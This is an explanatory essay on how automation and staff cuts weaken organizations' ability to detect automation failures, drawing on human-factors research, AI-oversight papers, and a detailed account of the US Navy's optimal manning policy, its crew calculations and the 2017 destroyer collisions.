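# Reduced Staffing and the Loss of an Organization's Ability to Check Its Automation

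## What an organization needs in order to catch automation failures

When an organization automates a job, it usually then employs fewer of the people who used to do it. Many of those people also noticed when something was wrong because they did the work directly, though no job description mentioned this. Without them, the organization may lose its ability to notice when the automation fails. Since at least the 1980s, engineers and psychologists have studied whether, how, and under what conditions this happens, mostly in chemical plants, nuclear control rooms and cockpits.

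The US Navy is the fullest example. From 2001 it shrank the crews of its ships under an initiative called optimal manning, and after 2010 it began to put sailors back. In the summer of 2017, two of its destroyers, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships about nine weeks apart, and 17 sailors died. Both ships had people on watch, but they did not work out what was going wrong soon enough to prevent the collisions. How much the smaller crews contributed is not straightforward to establish.

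### The parts of checking capacity

Checking capacity is an organization's ability to detect and correct a given kind of automation failure in time to prevent harm. A plant can have this capacity for a valve that sticks but lack it for a sensor that drifts a little every week. The capacity depends on having enough people who are skilled and awake, can see what the system is doing, and have the time and authority to act.

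Suppose a pharmacy has a machine that fills bottles and a pharmacist who checks each one before a patient gets it. One evening a technician loads the machine with tablets of the wrong strength. The pharmacist will probably catch the error. She won't if she is at dinner and nobody is covering for her, or if she qualified last month and doesn't know what the right tablets look like. She may well miss it in the fourteenth hour of a shift. If the machine seals the bottles in opaque bags, she can't see the tablets, however skilled she is. If forty people are waiting and only head office may stop the machine, she might see the error and still let bottles go out. Adding a second pharmacist would help cover the dinner break, but neither pharmacist could see inside the bags.

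Philosophers and computer scientists who study AI oversight have arrived at a similar list. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer is effective only with causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Their list describes a single overseer, so it doesn't cover the number of overseers. It adds willingness, which matters because someone may have the authority to shut down a plant but not use it for fear of the cost.

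*Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) is a study for Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had noticed chemical sites cutting their operating teams. Its method is to check whether skilled operators supervise the process continuously, whether helpers can arrive in time, and whether someone else will phone the fire brigade so that the operator can concentrate on the plant. If the control-room operator sometimes walks out into the plant, the assessor compares his longest absence with the shortest time in which the process could become unrecoverable, then asks what would happen if he fell over.

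How much capacity an extra person adds can depend on the crew's displays. Brabazon and Conlin report experiments with nuclear control-room crews in Finland and Norway that varied crew size and displays. Larger crews did better with conventional displays, which left operators to piece the readings together, but an extra person seemed to add little when advanced displays combined the readings for them. Workload still went up with the advanced displays, and it went up most in the smaller crews.

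### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people struggle to back up machines. It is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers who consider operators unreliable try to design them out, but designers make errors too, and they leave operators the tasks they could not think how to automate. Those tasks amount to watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone who can.

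Operators need skill with the controls to take over from automation. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice's output swings back and forth around the target. Fine timing fades without use, so experts who have spent years watching a screen may have become novices again. They also have trouble working out what is wrong in the plant, because a swing might come from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. And they take over when something is wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual.

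Operators also lose the ability to diagnose faults. People recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Most importantly for staffing, she observed that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day. Those plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If she was right, an organization could automate, see nothing go wrong for a decade, conclude that automation was safe, and discover that it lacked these skills when the former manual operators retired.

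Operators also need short-lived knowledge of the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time and has to decide with minimal information.

Monitoring automation is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. So an alarm system has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If engineers installed a computer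 because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging those decisions.

Her conclusion was that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a human hand, may need the greatest investment in training.

The evidence for this argument is limited and uneven. Experiments support the half-hour limit, but the point about generations was a concern that she passed on. She also said where the argument does not apply. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response can help. Checking by people matters most when stopping is dangerous or expensive, as with an aircraft in flight, and there is some time to think.

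### Lost awareness, deference and lost skill

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of operator that the phrase "the operator failed to notice" can describe.

Even an expert can miss an automation failure after losing situation awareness, which is a person's current understanding of what the system and its surroundings are doing and where they are heading. People who only monitor tend to lose this awareness and are then "out of the loop". Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes the loss to poor displays, failing vigilance and the disengagement that comes with watching. She cites a count of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. She argues that more reliable automation makes the problem worse, since overseers become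 less likely to have the critical information when they need it. They may also not realize that they lack it, since across 37 studies people's ratings of their own awareness were only very weakly related to objective measures of it.

A reviewer may also defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to miss what an automated aid fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice. Gan and Gan, citing the main review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), note that experts show this bias too and that training has not prevented it. The review also found that operators become complacent, paying less attention to the automated task, when manual tasks compete for their attention. A manager who cuts a team and divides its duties among those who remain creates that competition.

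Deskilling affects the third person, who has lost the skill or never learned it because automation did the work that would have given them practice.

An organization can use tests to tell whether a reviewer is deskilled, deferential to the automation, or expert but out of the loop. When reviewers get fresh cases, enough time and no aid, the deskilled one does badly and the other two do well. When they get an aid that is sometimes wrong, the deferential one begins to miss things. The expert who is out of the loop may pass both tests and fail only when called into a live situation halfway through. The remedies also differ, since extra practice will do little for a reviewer who already has the skill but trusts the machine more.

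Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, treat all of these problems as parts of one process, in which supervising AI agents (programs that carry out many steps with little direction) wears down the supervisor. They add "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. These problems may well make one another worse, but a study showing that people approve bad suggestions is not evidence that they have lost the ability to recognize them.

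### Operators and organizations

Bainbridge's argument is about individual operators losing their skills. Even if they do, an organization could keep its ability to check its automation by paying for simulators, rotating staff through manual work, or employing two people where one would normally do. It could also lose that ability by dismissing operators whose skills would never have declined.

Managers decide how many people to keep, whether newcomers learn the manual job, and what gets counted and reported upward. The last decision determines whether anyone finds out that the first two went badly. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004), a guide to applying Brabazon and Conlin's method, reports that the British regulator HSE had observed companies cutting staff and changing roles "without considering possible adverse effects on safety and health". Brabazon and Conlin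 had advised going one step at a time. A company that expects better alarm software to make up for a smaller team should gain experience with the software before changing the staffing.

An organization can lose its ability to check its automation without being careless. Gan and Gan model an organization that foresees the decay of its reviewers' skill and bears the full loss from every error they miss. If its automated checker is good enough, the organization still stops giving reviewers routine practice, because their skill adds almost nothing on an ordinary day.

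### Fewer errors overall

That organization may be making the right choice. People miss errors every day, and automation that removes many of them can lower the total even if nobody catches its rare failures. Human overseers also introduce mistakes, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges while arguing for better oversight.

Gan and Gan's simulation puts numbers on the trade. These are outputs of a model, with parameters chosen for illustration.

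| Share of errors missed | Weaker automated checker | Stronger automated checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over a long history | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| While the checker is out of action | 23.0% | 41.3% |

The organization with the stronger checker does much better overall but much worse during an outage. The overall result assumes that errors occur at the same rate whether or not the checker works. If whatever disabled the checker also caused errors, the stronger checker's advantage would shrink. Simple arithmetic on the model's figures shows that the two organizations would do equally well overall if about 40 percent of all errors fell within outages, roughly double the share assumed. The table also counts every error as equally bad. An organization that fears one catastrophe more than a thousand small mistakes would give the second row more weight.

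An organization can also be safe without keeping skilled people in reserve. Gan and Gan point out that it may need few or no human checkers where a second, independent check exists, or where it can safely postpone the decision or suspend the service. According to slides on a NASA website, heavier automation makes failures harder to handle, but displays that make the automation's workings more visible could reduce that harm without giving up the benefits. An organization can therefore lose checking capacity and become safer, so evidence of the loss is not enough to determine whether the cuts were a mistake.

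### The causal chain

For staff cuts to have caused a failure that people would otherwise have caught, each of the following has to hold.

1. The organization cut staff, or stopped replacing them, because it expected automation to do their work.
2. The people it lost had been catching errors, whether or not anyone had assigned them to.
3. Those who remained were too few, or lacked the skill, alertness, information, time or authority to do the same.
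4. The automation failed, or misled its users, in a way that no alarm, second check or automatic shutdown dealt with.
5. The remaining people missed the failure or responded too late, and the earlier staff would have caught it.
6. The organization did not discover its lost capacity, or could not rebuild it, before the failure came.

The fifth link is the hardest to establish because it concerns a crew that was not there. Accident reports are of limited help. Brabazon and Conlin found that reports on refineries and similar plants rarely named staffing as a cause, although they often mentioned training and heavy workloads. They suggested that the cuts were too recent to have left much of a record, that staffing is difficult to isolate as a cause, and that investigators may have taken team size as given. A report that never mentions crew size is therefore only weak evidence that crew size did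 not matter, and it is no evidence that it did. The strongest support Brabazon and Conlin could offer for a safe minimum was research on nuclear plant simulators, where teams below a certain size could no longer keep control.

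## How the US Navy calculated smaller crews, and where the work went

The Navy calculates how many sailors each ship needs. For an average destroyer, the number fell from 324 enlisted sailors in 2001 to 259 by 2009. Part of the drop came from giving crews fewer tasks at sea. The rest came from new assumptions about how much work a sailor does in a week, without removing any tasks.

The Navy wanted smaller crews to save money, and so did the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. According to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), operating and supporting a ship makes up about 65 percent of its total cost, and personnel account for about half of that, or roughly a third of what a ship costs over its life. GAO urged the Navy to set crew-size goals for new ships using human systems integration, a method in which designers assign each of a ship's tasks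 to people, software or hardware, whichever is most cost-effective. GAO also expected this to make ships safer, because it attributed an estimated 80 percent of ship accidents to human error.

That advice concerned unbuilt ships, whose designers could still choose equipment to suit a small crew. Under optimal manning, which began in October 2001, the Navy took sailors off cruisers and destroyers that were already in service.

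### From workload to crew

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) describes the calculation in four steps.

1. Analysts visit a ship and measure the work its crew has to do at sea, both at battle stations and on a wartime deployment. They use whichever workload is greater.
2. A computer model converts the workload into required positions, the jobs that the ship needs.
3. The Navy estimates how much money it will have and decides which required positions to pay for. These are the funded positions.
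4. Personnel officers assign sailors to the funded positions. They usually have fewer sailors available than positions, so some jobs stay empty. The others are filled positions.

The calculation covers enlisted sailors only. The Navy does not base its officer numbers on workload, and they hardly changed.

In simplified form, the second step looks like this:

required positions = weekly hours of work × (1 + allowance) ÷ weekly hours per sailor

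The Navy added time to its job estimates because work takes longer on a ship than on paper. A "productivity allowance" covered fatigue, rough conditions, personal needs and interruptions. A "make ready/put away" allowance covered fetching manuals and tools, walking to the job and putting everything back. The Navy took the weekly hours per sailor from the Navy Standard Workweek, a planning figure that does not limit how long a captain can keep people working.

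Planners can therefore get a smaller crew by reducing the work, by assuming that it goes faster, or by assuming that sailors work longer hours. Only reducing the work makes the ship easier to run.

### Fewer lookouts and merged watches

Optimal manning began with pilot projects on the cruiser USS Mobile Bay and the destroyer USS Milius, where the Navy tested whether technology and different watch arrangements could reduce the workload at sea. A watchstander is a crew member on duty at a station such as the helm, a lookout post or a radar. The Navy then eliminated the port and starboard lookouts under typical conditions at sea and merged some stations so that one watchstander did the work of several. It applied these changes to its cruisers and destroyers in March 2004.

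GAO gave the Navy some credit for the pilots, which included the job task analysis and work studies that the Navy's own instructions call for, and for consulting the crews. But in its 2010 written reply to GAO, the Navy conceded that it should re-examine parts of optimal manning because of workload reductions that were "anticipated, but not achieved".

A workload study can also describe tasks accurately but omit some of what a watchstander contributes. A lookout on the port side watches the water directly, without relying on radar, so can notice a ship that the radar operator has missed or misread. Two people at neighboring stations can notice each other's mistakes. If analysts record a lookout as a task that a sensor can do, or two stations as tasks that one person has time for, they count the hours correctly but lose these checks, because nobody had listed them as work.

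### Changing the planning standards

In February 2002, while the pilot programs were still being tested, Navy headquarters told its manpower analysts to change the model's standards to reduce the number of required positions. The analysts raised the workweek from 67 to 70 hours. They cut the productivity allowance from a uniform 20 percent to between 2 and 8 percent, and the make-ready allowance from 30 to 15 percent.

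This simplified example uses an invented workload of 10,000 hours a week and leaves out the make-ready allowance. Under the old standards, a ship with that workload needs 179 people (10,000 × 1.20 ÷ 67). Under the new ones, it needs between 146 (10,000 × 1.02 ÷ 70) and 154 (10,000 × 1.08 ÷ 70). The ship loses 25 to 33 positions with no change in its workload.

The longer workweek accounts for only about eight of those positions. The rest disappear because planners now assume that sailors lose much less time to fatigue and interruptions than before. They changed this assumption when they lengthened the workweek, although a longer week would, if anything, make sailors more tired.

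GAO found no evidence that the Navy had done the analysis its instructions require for such changes. Officials said they had changed the standards to reduce required positions to the number already funded. They considered the old requirements too high because cruisers and destroyers had historically functioned with fewer sailors than the model calculated.

That argument has some merit, since cruisers still went to sea in 2001 with an average of 342 enlisted sailors against a requirement of 383. But a ship can go to sea while its crew works longer hours than planned or puts off repairs, and officials offered no measurement of either. The requirement is also meant to measure how far the Navy's budget falls short of what a ship needs, and it cannot do that if planners adjust it to match the budget.

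Officials also said that a 2001 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the Navy, had found that the workweek could be longer. GAO found that the study used workload data from one ship, and that the study itself said the Navy should not use it to lengthen the workweek for other ships. The Naval Audit Service objected in 2005 that the new standards lacked verifiable analysis. The Navy answered that it had requested funding for a formal study, but in April 2010 GAO found no evidence that anyone had carried it out.

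### How far crews fell

GAO's averages for enlisted sailors show the combined effect of the pilots and the new standards.

| Enlisted sailors per ship | 2001 | 2009 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruisers: required | 383 | 301 | −21% |
| Cruisers: funded | 345 | 295 | −14% |
| Cruisers: filled | 342 | 291 | −15% |
| Destroyers: required | 324 | 259 | −20% |
| Destroyers: funded | 292 | 251 | −14% |
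| Destroyers: filled | 290 | 240 | −17% |

The figures do not show how much of the fall came from each source. In the worked example, the new standards alone cut the crew by 14 to 19 percent. However, the example applies the productivity allowance to every hour, while the Navy applied it only to work it classed as productive.

Officials had wanted to reduce the number of required positions to the number the Navy funded, but funding then fell too. In 2001, an average cruiser had 38 more required positions than funded ones. By 2004, both numbers were 308, which was 37 fewer positions than the Navy had funded in 2001.

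The lower requirement also made ships look better staffed. On the average cruiser, the share of required positions that were filled rose from 89 percent in 2001 to 97 percent in 2009, even though the crew had shrunk by 51 people.

Crews shrank slowly because, a Navy official told GAO, the Navy did not remove anyone from the ships but waited for sailors' assignments to end and did not replace them. In 2004, when the new requirement for cruisers was 308, the average cruiser still had 347 enlisted sailors, slightly more than in 2001. Anyone studying how ships were coping with the cuts that year would have been studying crews that had not yet shrunk. The average cruiser lost 56 enlisted sailors over the next five years.

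### Work the calculation left out

The analysts measured work at sea because the Navy had long assumed, without ever testing it, that a ship has more work there than in port. In interviews, officers and senior enlisted sailors on 11 ships consistently told GAO that work in port was growing.

One reason was guard duty. The Navy had tightened its rules for protecting ships against terrorist attack, which meant more armed watches in port, and training and weapons qualifications for the sailors who stood them. The calculation did not include this work because it happened in port.

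The crew-size calculation also did not include repair work that moved from shore to ship. The Navy had shore workshops for jobs that a crew lacked the time or equipment to do. In 2004 it merged them, along with several other organizations, into seven regional maintenance centers. The centers' workforce then shrank, and crews said the centers offered fewer services than the old workshops had. Crews took on some of the work while the Navy was cutting their numbers too.

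Crews also have fewer people in port, because sailors take leave and attend courses then. If a quarter of a crew were away, for example, the remaining sailors could keep to their normal hours only if the ship had a quarter less work in port than at sea. According to Navy Times' account of GAO's 2017 findings, some departments told GAO in a later round of interviews that they had just as much work in port as at sea. Sailors from all 12 crews in that round described being overworked in port.

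Ships also lent sailors to other commands, for example to help another ship prepare for an inspection. The Navy sent others to support the Army and Marine Corps in the wars of the time, taking 1,224 directly from cruisers and destroyers between 2006 and 2009. This took only about 2 percent of enlisted cruiser crews in 2009, but the ships got no replacements, and most of those who left were petty officers, the experienced middle ranks who also train junior sailors. Crews told GAO that they could no longer easily spare even one person.

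Warships refuel and resupply under way by steaming close alongside a supply ship, which is dangerous. Destroyer crews told GAO that they used to operate two transfer stations at once, but after the cuts they had enough people for only one, so they spent longer alongside.

John Pendleton, the GAO director who led the agency's later work on crews, stated the general rule in the GAO podcast *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017): "The amount of work doesn't go down." Sailors did some of that work by working longer hours. A 2014 Navy study found that they did about 90 hours of productive work a week, where planners had allowed for 70. At that rate, 78 sailors do the work that planners using the model would assign to 100.

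Crews put off the rest of the work, and told GAO in 2010 that they might not get to some maintenance at all. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony to the Senate after that summer's collisions, states that reports of degraded or broken equipment nearly doubled between 2009 and 2014. Smaller crews cannot be the only cause, because the Navy was putting sailors back on ships for most of those years. Whatever the cause, faulty equipment affects a crew's ability to check its automation, since even a skilled and rested watchstander depends on working instruments.

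### Savings and maintenance costs

In 2010 the Navy concluded that optimal manning had harmed its ships' readiness and began to restore crews. In 2017 GAO compared the Navy's personnel savings with its maintenance spending. Pendleton's testimony gives the changes in average yearly cost per ship between the start of optimal manning and 2015, in millions of 2015 dollars. The last column adds the personnel and maintenance changes.

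| Ship type | Personnel | Maintenance | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft carriers | −14.6 | +41.0 | +26.4 |
| Cruisers | −0.7 | +12.7 | +12.0 |
| Dock landing ships | +0.8 | +8.8 | +9.6 |
| Destroyers | −0.6 | +9.3 | +8.7 |
| Amphibious assault ships | −10.8 | +14.7 | +3.9 |

For every type of ship, maintenance costs rose by more than personnel costs fell. *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017), an article on GAO's blog, concluded that the experiment had "backfired".

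GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) reports that Navy officials attributed the higher maintenance costs to smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, but GAO did not isolate the effect of crew size. It compared one period with another, without a group of similar ships whose crews were not cut. The Navy had partly restored the crews by 2015, so the comparison shows smaller personnel savings than there were when crews were smallest.

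The Navy saved nothing on personnel for its dock landing ships, which carry troops and landing craft, yet their maintenance costs rose almost as much as those of destroyers. This is a reason for caution about blaming smaller crews for the higher maintenance costs, but it is not conclusive, because pay was rising and a smaller crew could cost as much as a larger one had. Maintenance costs for most types of ship also kept rising after optimal manning ended. The Navy may have been catching up on years of postponed repairs, or something other than crew size may have been driving up costs all along.

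So the table is good evidence that the Navy did not get the overall savings it wanted, but weak evidence of how much damage the smaller crews did. In September 2017, Pendleton went further than the May audit, telling senators that the condition of ships had declined with fewer sailors and that this decline contributed to cost increases that outweighed any savings. The cost figures had not changed since the audit, but the two fatal collisions had happened in the meantime.

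The Navy produced better evidence that the crews were too small when it finally measured the work. It completed a fleet-wide workload study in 2018, and in 2019 it made work in port a primary factor in its calculation of crew size. The new standards raised the requirement for its main class of destroyers by 32 sailors, or about 10 percent.

### Ships designed for small crews

These results may have occurred because the Navy took sailors off ships already designed for larger crews. In 2003, GAO had advised designing the ship and the small crew together, and the Navy tried this with two new classes. Designing or running a ship with the fewest people thought able to operate it, usually with automation handling the remaining work, is often called minimal manning.

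The more ambitious of the two was the DD(X) destroyer, which became the Zumwalt class. The Navy wanted a crew 60 to 70 percent smaller than on the previous class, and GAO estimated that this could save about $18 billion over the lives of 32 ships. The Navy built only three, and their share of that saving would be about $1.7 billion even if their crews had stayed as small as planned. Three ships also give little evidence about minimal manning in general.

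The Littoral Combat Ship is a small, fast warship for shallow coastal waters. It carries interchangeable sets of equipment for fighting surface vessels, hunting submarines or clearing mines. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2010) describes a plan for 78 people to sail on it: a core crew of 40 to run the ship, about 15 to operate the mission equipment, and 23 with the aircraft. A frigate had a crew of about 170. The core crew would have no administrative staff and would do little maintenance at sea. Contractors would fly out to do the maintenance.

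The first long test came in 2013, when USS Freedom spent ten months deployed to Singapore. The Navy already knew its crews were tired, so it added 10 sailors to the core crew. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) reports that the crew still averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, which was no better than earlier studies had found for 40-person crews.

Even with 50 people, the core crew relied on the 19 sailors who were aboard to operate the surface-warfare equipment to also stand watches and help maintain the engines. Those sailors could do this because all of them had jobs that matched jobs in the core crew. Only three or four people in the 20-person mine-clearing team would have had matching jobs, and only one in the 15-person antisubmarine team. Engineers on the Freedom told GAO they did not know how their department would cope if the ship sailed with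 either of those teams.

They also had contractors on board, who in effect served as extra, highly experienced engineers and were always on watch in the engine spaces. Crew members said that the ship would not have got under way without them. The ship's plan had not included the contractors. When Navy analysts then set out to calculate the crew the Freedom needed, they started from the official plan, in which the core crew and the mission team worked separately. GAO warned that the result would leave out much of the work that mission sailors and contractors were doing for the core crew, much as the cruiser and destroyer calculation had left out work in port.

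Automation did take over some of the monitoring successfully. The Freedom's air compressors had often failed before the deployment. In Singapore, sensors monitored them constantly, and the Navy replaced the compressors before they could break down. Sensors work well for this kind of fault, which is known in advance and gives measurable warning.

Other machinery did break down, and the ship lost 55 mission days to mechanical problems. It also had to return to port every 25 days for five days of maintenance. It spent 58 percent of its deployment in port in Singapore, while other ships deployed to the region typically spend about 20 percent in port. Crew members slept least when major equipment failed, so at least some of the overwork resulted from breakdowns rather than causing them.

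Engine trouble later ended the first deployment of USS Fort Worth and stopped USS Milwaukee on the voyage from its shipyard to its home port. The head of the Navy ordered a review in 2016. According to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022), the Navy attributed the engineering failures across the class to shortfalls in crew training, ship design and construction quality. The Navy did not list crew size, although training is harder to separate from crew size on a ship where every sailor has to hold several jobs.

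After the review, the Navy merged the core crew and the mission team into a single crew of about 70. Small crews of multi-skilled sailors were hard to keep fully staffed. An engineman, for example, might also have to be qualified to manage hazardous materials, so a replacement needed both skills. One of the two squadrons that manage the ships reported unexpected vacancies every year from 2012 to 2020.

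Moving the maintenance to contractors also made it harder to return the work to sailors later. The Navy had not bought all the technical data for the ships' engines, steering, radar and other important systems, so when it decided that sailors should do more of the repairs, it lacked some of the information they needed. Hiring more sailors would not by itself have supplied that information. Contractors also added to the crew's work, because sailors had to escort them around the ship for security and safety reasons.

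The ship was not cheap to own. In 2014 GAO estimated that it cost $79 million a year, including purchase, compared with $54 million for a frigate and $88 million for a much larger destroyer. The Defense Department objected that the cost data were not comparable across types of ship. The Navy's estimate for operating and supporting 35 of the ships over 25 years rose from $38 billion in 2011 to more than $60 billion in 2018, adjusted for inflation.

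The Navy once planned to buy 55 Littoral Combat Ships but later settled on 35. By February 2021 it intended to retire the first four, which it had already set aside for testing. In *Cannibalized parts, systems that sailors can't fix* (Defense News, 2021), Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the Navy, said he wanted to move from "a contractor-centric maintenance model to a sailor-centric maintenance model". Contractors did about 95 percent of the maintenance on one of the ship's two versions in 2020. A squadron commander later told Defense News that Navy teams were doing more than 60 percent of it and that the goal was 95. In May 2024 the Navy told GAO that, following a change in the law, it had also switched from two alternating crews per ship to one.

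Sailors can take the work back only if there are enough of them. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) found that the Navy was still not filling all the required positions on its ships. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy's Manning Shortage is Hurting Underway Maintenance* reports that, in a survey for that audit, 63 percent of ships' second-in-command officers found it moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors they had.

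## Training cut at the same time as the people who could teach

While the Navy was shrinking its crews, it shortened the training that officers and sailors received before they joined a ship. Newcomers then had more to learn on board and fewer people to teach them.

### Six computer discs instead of a six-month course

Surface warfare officers drive the Navy's ships, manage their systems and lead their crews. Until 2003, new officers spent six months at a school in Newport, Rhode Island. According to GAO, instructors there taught navigation, ship handling, communication, maintenance and engineering. Students practiced in simulators and on patrol craft, and had classified lessons on American and enemy radar, sonar and weapons. They then trained on the job aboard a ship before taking the test to qualify.

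In January 2003 the Navy replaced the course with six computer discs, which new officers worked through on their first ship. After finishing the discs and qualifying for certain watches, they spent three weeks in Newport, then went back to the ship to prepare for the test.

Officials estimated that the change saved about $50 million a year. They also said that officers now qualified sooner, but they based this on a single comparison with earlier years. GAO could not check the claim, because many ships had not reported their qualification data and the Navy had no baseline from before the change. Even if officers did qualify sooner, the reason might be that they learned faster or that their captains expected less.

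In August 2004, the Navy replaced eight separate schools for enlisted engineers with a single common course. The schools had taught mostly with instructors in classrooms and labs, while the new course was partly taught by instructors and partly self-paced on a computer. The average time to complete the training fell from 101 days to 71.

### Who was left to teach

Both changes moved basic teaching from schools to ships, much as the Navy had moved repair work from shore workshops to crews. The Navy did not measure how much extra teaching crews then had to do, so its savings estimate leaves out that cost.

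The Navy's crew-size model may also have left out teaching. In its reply to GAO, the Navy wrote that a review of the standard workweek would have to account properly for the workload of trainers and trainees, given the move to computer-based and on-the-job training. If planners omit teaching from a ship's workload, the model will show the people who do it as spare.

The crew cuts left junior enlisted sailors with fewer senior sailors to learn from. The number of officers hardly changed, but new officers also learn from experienced enlisted sailors, who now had more work and less time to teach.

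GAO heard about the results from captains, other officers and senior enlisted sailors on 11 ships. Many said that people taught by computer needed more on-the-job training than those taught in a classroom, and that smaller crews made that training harder to provide. One officer compared the new training to learning car repair from the internet without touching a car. Many senior enlisted sailors said they now directly supervised work that juniors used to do alone, or did it themselves.

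When a senior does a junior's work, the job gets done that day, but the senior has less time to check other people's work and the junior doesn't get the practice. The ship can appear to be coping while both become less useful as checkers.

Some commanders tried to replace the lost training themselves. One captain set up a classroom on his ship, where new officers spent several days with different members of the crew learning skills that the old course had taught. In 2008 the head of the surface force ordered a three-week introductory course with lectures and simulators. Its instructors were volunteers from the Navy's training groups and senior officers from nearby ships, so teaching still took some officers away from work on their ships.

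This evidence comes from interviews, and experienced people in many trades think that newcomers know less than newcomers once did. The Naval Inspector General reached similar conclusions in 2009, but also largely by asking people. His inspectors found that trainees mainly wanted to finish quickly, because finishing made them eligible for the next step toward promotion. The inspectors looked for a valid way to compare what sailors learned under the two systems but could not find one.

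### A test that favored the new training

In the one controlled comparison that GAO describes, however, students who took the new course retained more knowledge than those who took the old one. The Navy's engineering training center taught half of a group of students each curriculum, and a separate Navy training organization tested both halves.

Shorter or computer-based training is not necessarily worse. The old engineering courses may have contained a lot that students did not need or soon forgot.

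But the Navy tested the students only once, after they finished training, and did not test them again on their ships. The test measured what they knew, not whether they could find a fault in a running engine. Both of the engineering courses it compared had instructors, so it is weak evidence about officers who learned from discs. A student who did better on the test could still need an experienced sailor's help on the ship, which is where crew cuts would matter.

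### Testing officers after the collisions

The Navy dropped the discs in late 2010 and went back to teaching new officers in classrooms and simulators before their first ship. By 2017 the basic course lasted nine weeks, compared with the earlier six months, and included 113 hours on ship driving, 32 of them in simulators. GAO had recommended in 2010 that the Navy measure how training affected officers' performance. The Navy agreed, but Pendleton reported in 2019 that it had not done so for the discs or for the courses that followed.

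From January to March 2018, after the two fatal collisions, the Navy assessed 164 officers who had recently qualified as officer of the deck, the person who leads the team driving the ship. Three inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command conducted each assessment. They found significant problems with 29 officers (18 percent) and had some concerns about another 108 (66 percent). Officials at the officers' school said that those with significant problems probably should not have qualified, because they had broken fundamental rules of ship driving, among other failings.

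The results show that the restored course, followed by time on a ship, still did not reliably produce competent ship drivers. They do not measure the effect of the 2003 change, because these officers joined after the Navy dropped the discs.

In 2019 the Navy assessed 38 more officers and found no improvement. They had taken the basic course in 2017, before the Navy revised it, so this assessment did not test the new training either.

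The first good evidence on the new training came from a four-week ship-driving course that the Navy introduced in June 2019 for officers who had not yet been to sea. In *Unit Readiness in the Pacific Fleet*, testimony by the admiral in charge of the surface force, Brown (2020) compared the course's 462 graduates that year with the officers assessed in 2018. The share with significant deficiencies fell from 18 to 2 percent, while the share with none rose from 16 to 21 percent. That leaves about 77 percent of the graduates with deficiencies that were not significant.

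The officers in the 2018 group had spent one to two years on ships, yet course graduates with no sea time did better. This suggests that many of the 2018 officers learned little about avoiding collisions during those years. That would be a serious problem for the 2003 approach, which relied on officers learning mostly at sea. However, the graduates had just spent weeks practicing in heavy simulated traffic, and the school that taught the course had also developed the assessment. Their advantage may have faded once they were at sea.

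Pendleton's recommendations have since led the Navy to test officers when they return for later courses, before they are taught anything new, so the results reflect what they have retained and what they have learned at sea. By March 2022 the Navy had ten checks in place across an officer's career and was assessing more than 1,500 officers a year. GAO closed its recommendation because the Navy was now doing the testing, not because it had found that officers had improved.

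The checks also became stricter for more senior officers. Department heads, who run a ship's main departments and are in line for command, could once retake their ship-handling test until they passed. In 2018 the school limited them to three attempts, and five of the 256 it assessed that year lost their chance to advance. Brown reported that the Navy had also removed seven officers from ship-command training because of their results on such tests.

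### Too many trainees

Ships had too few experienced sailors but more trainee officers than they needed. GAO's 2021 audit found that from 2017 to 2021, ships required an average of 946 ensigns, the most junior officers, and the Navy supplied about 800 more. The Navy recruited extra ensigns so that enough would remain to become department heads at the eight-year point, because about 62 percent of surface warfare officers left surface warfare before then.

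The extra ensigns help with work on board, but they also need practice driving the ship, and a ship has only so many hours at sea. In early 2020 the destroyer USS Mustin averaged 18 trainee officers when it required six. If they shared practice equally, each would get a third of what the Navy's staffing plan would allow. Officers on other ships described the same problem to GAO in interviews. Adding people can therefore reduce an organization's future ability to check its automation if they compete for the practice they need to become skilled.

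Officers also got uneven amounts of practice. In one group interviewed for Pendleton's 2019 audit, officers said they had qualified as officer of the deck without standing watch at sea. Their captain had relied on their classroom and simulator work. Others had qualified on ships that spent much of their time under repair. The Navy later stopped assigning new officers to ships due for long repairs and extended their first tour from 24 to 30 months. GAO noted that these changes could worsen crowding, because new officers would have fewer ships to serve on and would stay on them longer.

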